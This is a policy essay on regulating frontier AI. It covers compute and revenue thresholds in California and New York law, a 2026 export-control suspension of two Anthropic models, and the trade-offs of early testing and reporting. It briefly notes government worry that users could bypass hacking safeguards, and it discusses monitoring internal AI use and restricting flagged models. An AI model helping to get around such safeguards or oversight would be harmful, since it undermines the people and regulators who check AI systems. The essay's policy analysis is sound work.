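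SB 53 gives these voluntary thresholds some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes it harder to ignore a threshold quietly. But a company can still move a threshold or otherwise weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Computing power and revenue as triggers

The advantage of computing power as a legal trigger is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can be as sure what the finished model will be able to do. The weakness is that better methods let companies reach the same ability with less computing power.

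According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not "frontier models" under California's law, and won't be under New York's.

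Anthropic itself may still be covered. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a single model that will exceed the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. But most of the duties apply to particular models. If the company had trained Osprey with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to report on Osprey to either state, however dangerous the model was. The EU's lower threshold would still apply.

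Suppose better methods divide the computing power needed for a fixed ability by *q* each year. If the ability needs *C*₀ operations today, the time until a company can reach it without crossing a threshold *K* is

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*K*) / ln *q*

If Osprey's abilities need 3 × 10^26 operations and *q* is 3, a rival can match them without crossing the state threshold after one year, and without crossing the European one after about 3.1 years. A law with a fixed threshold will therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss many later ones.

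Lawmakers in California expected to revise the numbers. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, four weeks after McCandlish's disclosure, and every year after that. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification looks difficult, since McCandlish said that people often overestimate the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

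backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion, that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous training runs. This is a serious problem for any agreement that watches only individual runs. Monitoring could still work better if it covered a company's total research, because finding an efficient method may require many experiments that don't count towards the final run. Once others know the method, however, they can skip most of those experiments.

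A bill introduced in the House on 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). Capabilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but a company that doesn't test its models has nothing to report. A lower computing threshold could partly solve this by requiring an early test, whose results would decide which further duties apply. It would also bring in more harmless models, so the first test would have to be cheap. Limits based on pre-training loss would catch some efficient models, but Kaplan objects that they would miss reinforcement learning.

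The revenue threshold has a different weakness. Companies must provide internal-use summaries and publish frameworks only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue comes mostly from released products, so a well-funded company that sold little and kept a dangerous model for its own research could avoid both duties. It would still have to report critical incidents if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

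The revenue threshold also takes effect late. A company whose annual revenue passes $500 million in February 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028, and in those 11 months it could develop and use a much more capable model. Today's leading companies are far above the threshold, so the delay matters mainly for new ones. Exempting companies with little revenue protects few small businesses from paperwork, because few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

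### The June 2026 shutdown

The US government has already restricted AI models under export-control law, which has no threshold for AI. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier AI model for national-security reasons.

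The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Mythos 5, available only to selected users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

The directive applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality, so American customers lost access even though the directive did not cover them. Older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

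Talks between Anthropic and the government ended the dispute. On 27 June Anthropic announced it could restore Mythos 5 to some organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as MeriTalk reports. Most customers had been without the models for 19 days.

The directive shows that a government can act very quickly after release without a new law. It also shows that release is an awkward time to start, because companies had already built Fable 5 into their products and were hurt by a disagreement between Anthropic and the government. Officials and Anthropic could have argued about the same safeguards in May with much less harm to customers.

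In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and early government access to those with advanced hacking abilities. Fable 5 launched less than two weeks later, so the order's 30-day review could not have finished by then. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about internal use. He pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

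Export controls also did little to reduce internal risk. The directive kept foreign employees away from the models, but American employees could presumably still use them, and the weights still existed. The directive would have reduced the danger from a foreign spy on the staff much more than the danger from the models' own behaviour.

### The costs of starting early

Early duties create sensitive records. A rival could use a detailed report on an unreleased model to build one like it, and a thief could use the report to decide which weights to steal. METR accepts in a January 2025 article that keeping a model secret provides some security. It compares responsible disclosure to the handling of software flaws, where people warn those who can act before they tell everyone else.

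California and New York keep internal-use reports confidential and restrict which officials can read them. This protects secrets, but it prevents independent researchers from noticing when a summary is too optimistic. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic suggests a partial solution. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew where they had to trust METR.

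Anthropic also said in September that it planned to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk teams have. Evaluators with that much access could check a company's summaries without publishing its secrets. A law could require every large developer to grant such access, so that uncooperative companies could not decline.

False alarms are another cost, because companies make many more internal versions than they release. The share of warnings that are correct is

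*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of versions that are dangerous, *s* the chance that the test flags a dangerous one and *f* the chance that it flags a safe one. Suppose a company makes 40 internal versions a year and one is dangerous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous versions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, only 19% of its warnings are correct. If every warning stops work for two weeks, the company loses nearly eight weeks a year to false alarms.

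A second, independent test of the flagged versions would raise the share of correct warnings to about 68%. It would also miss more dangerous versions, since each would have only an 81% chance of failing both tests. The company could reduce this risk by limiting a flagged model's access until the second test was finished, for example by cutting it off from the internet and from the training of its successor. Most of the research could continue under these limits.

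Testing also takes staff and computing time away from research. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a company could not repeat it for every version of a model that changes every few days. Quarterly reports take less work, but if a company discovers a dangerous ability at a random point in the quarter, the state waits a month and a half on average for the next summary. Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines which changes to a model require an earlier update.

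A better rule might require a new test whenever a model's test scores rise by a set amount or the model gains access to important systems. The European code already requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but companies decide what counts as material. A regulator could set a minimum, such as requiring a new assessment before a model gets permission to start training runs.

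Exempting academic research makes sense, and the RAISE Act does so for accredited institutions in New York. Exempting all research would save the most effort, but it would also cover research inside leading AI companies, which is one of the most dangerous uses of AI and the one that METR and Anthropic are most worried about.

Other industries accept duties at the research stage. According to Kwon and Casper, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed plans to regulators before and during trials. Drug development is also slow and expensive, which is a good reason not to copy those rules in full. But some early duties for AI are cheap compared with a training run. Telling a regulator that a model exists takes an afternoon, and a company that has spent heavily on a model already has a commercial reason to protect its weights.
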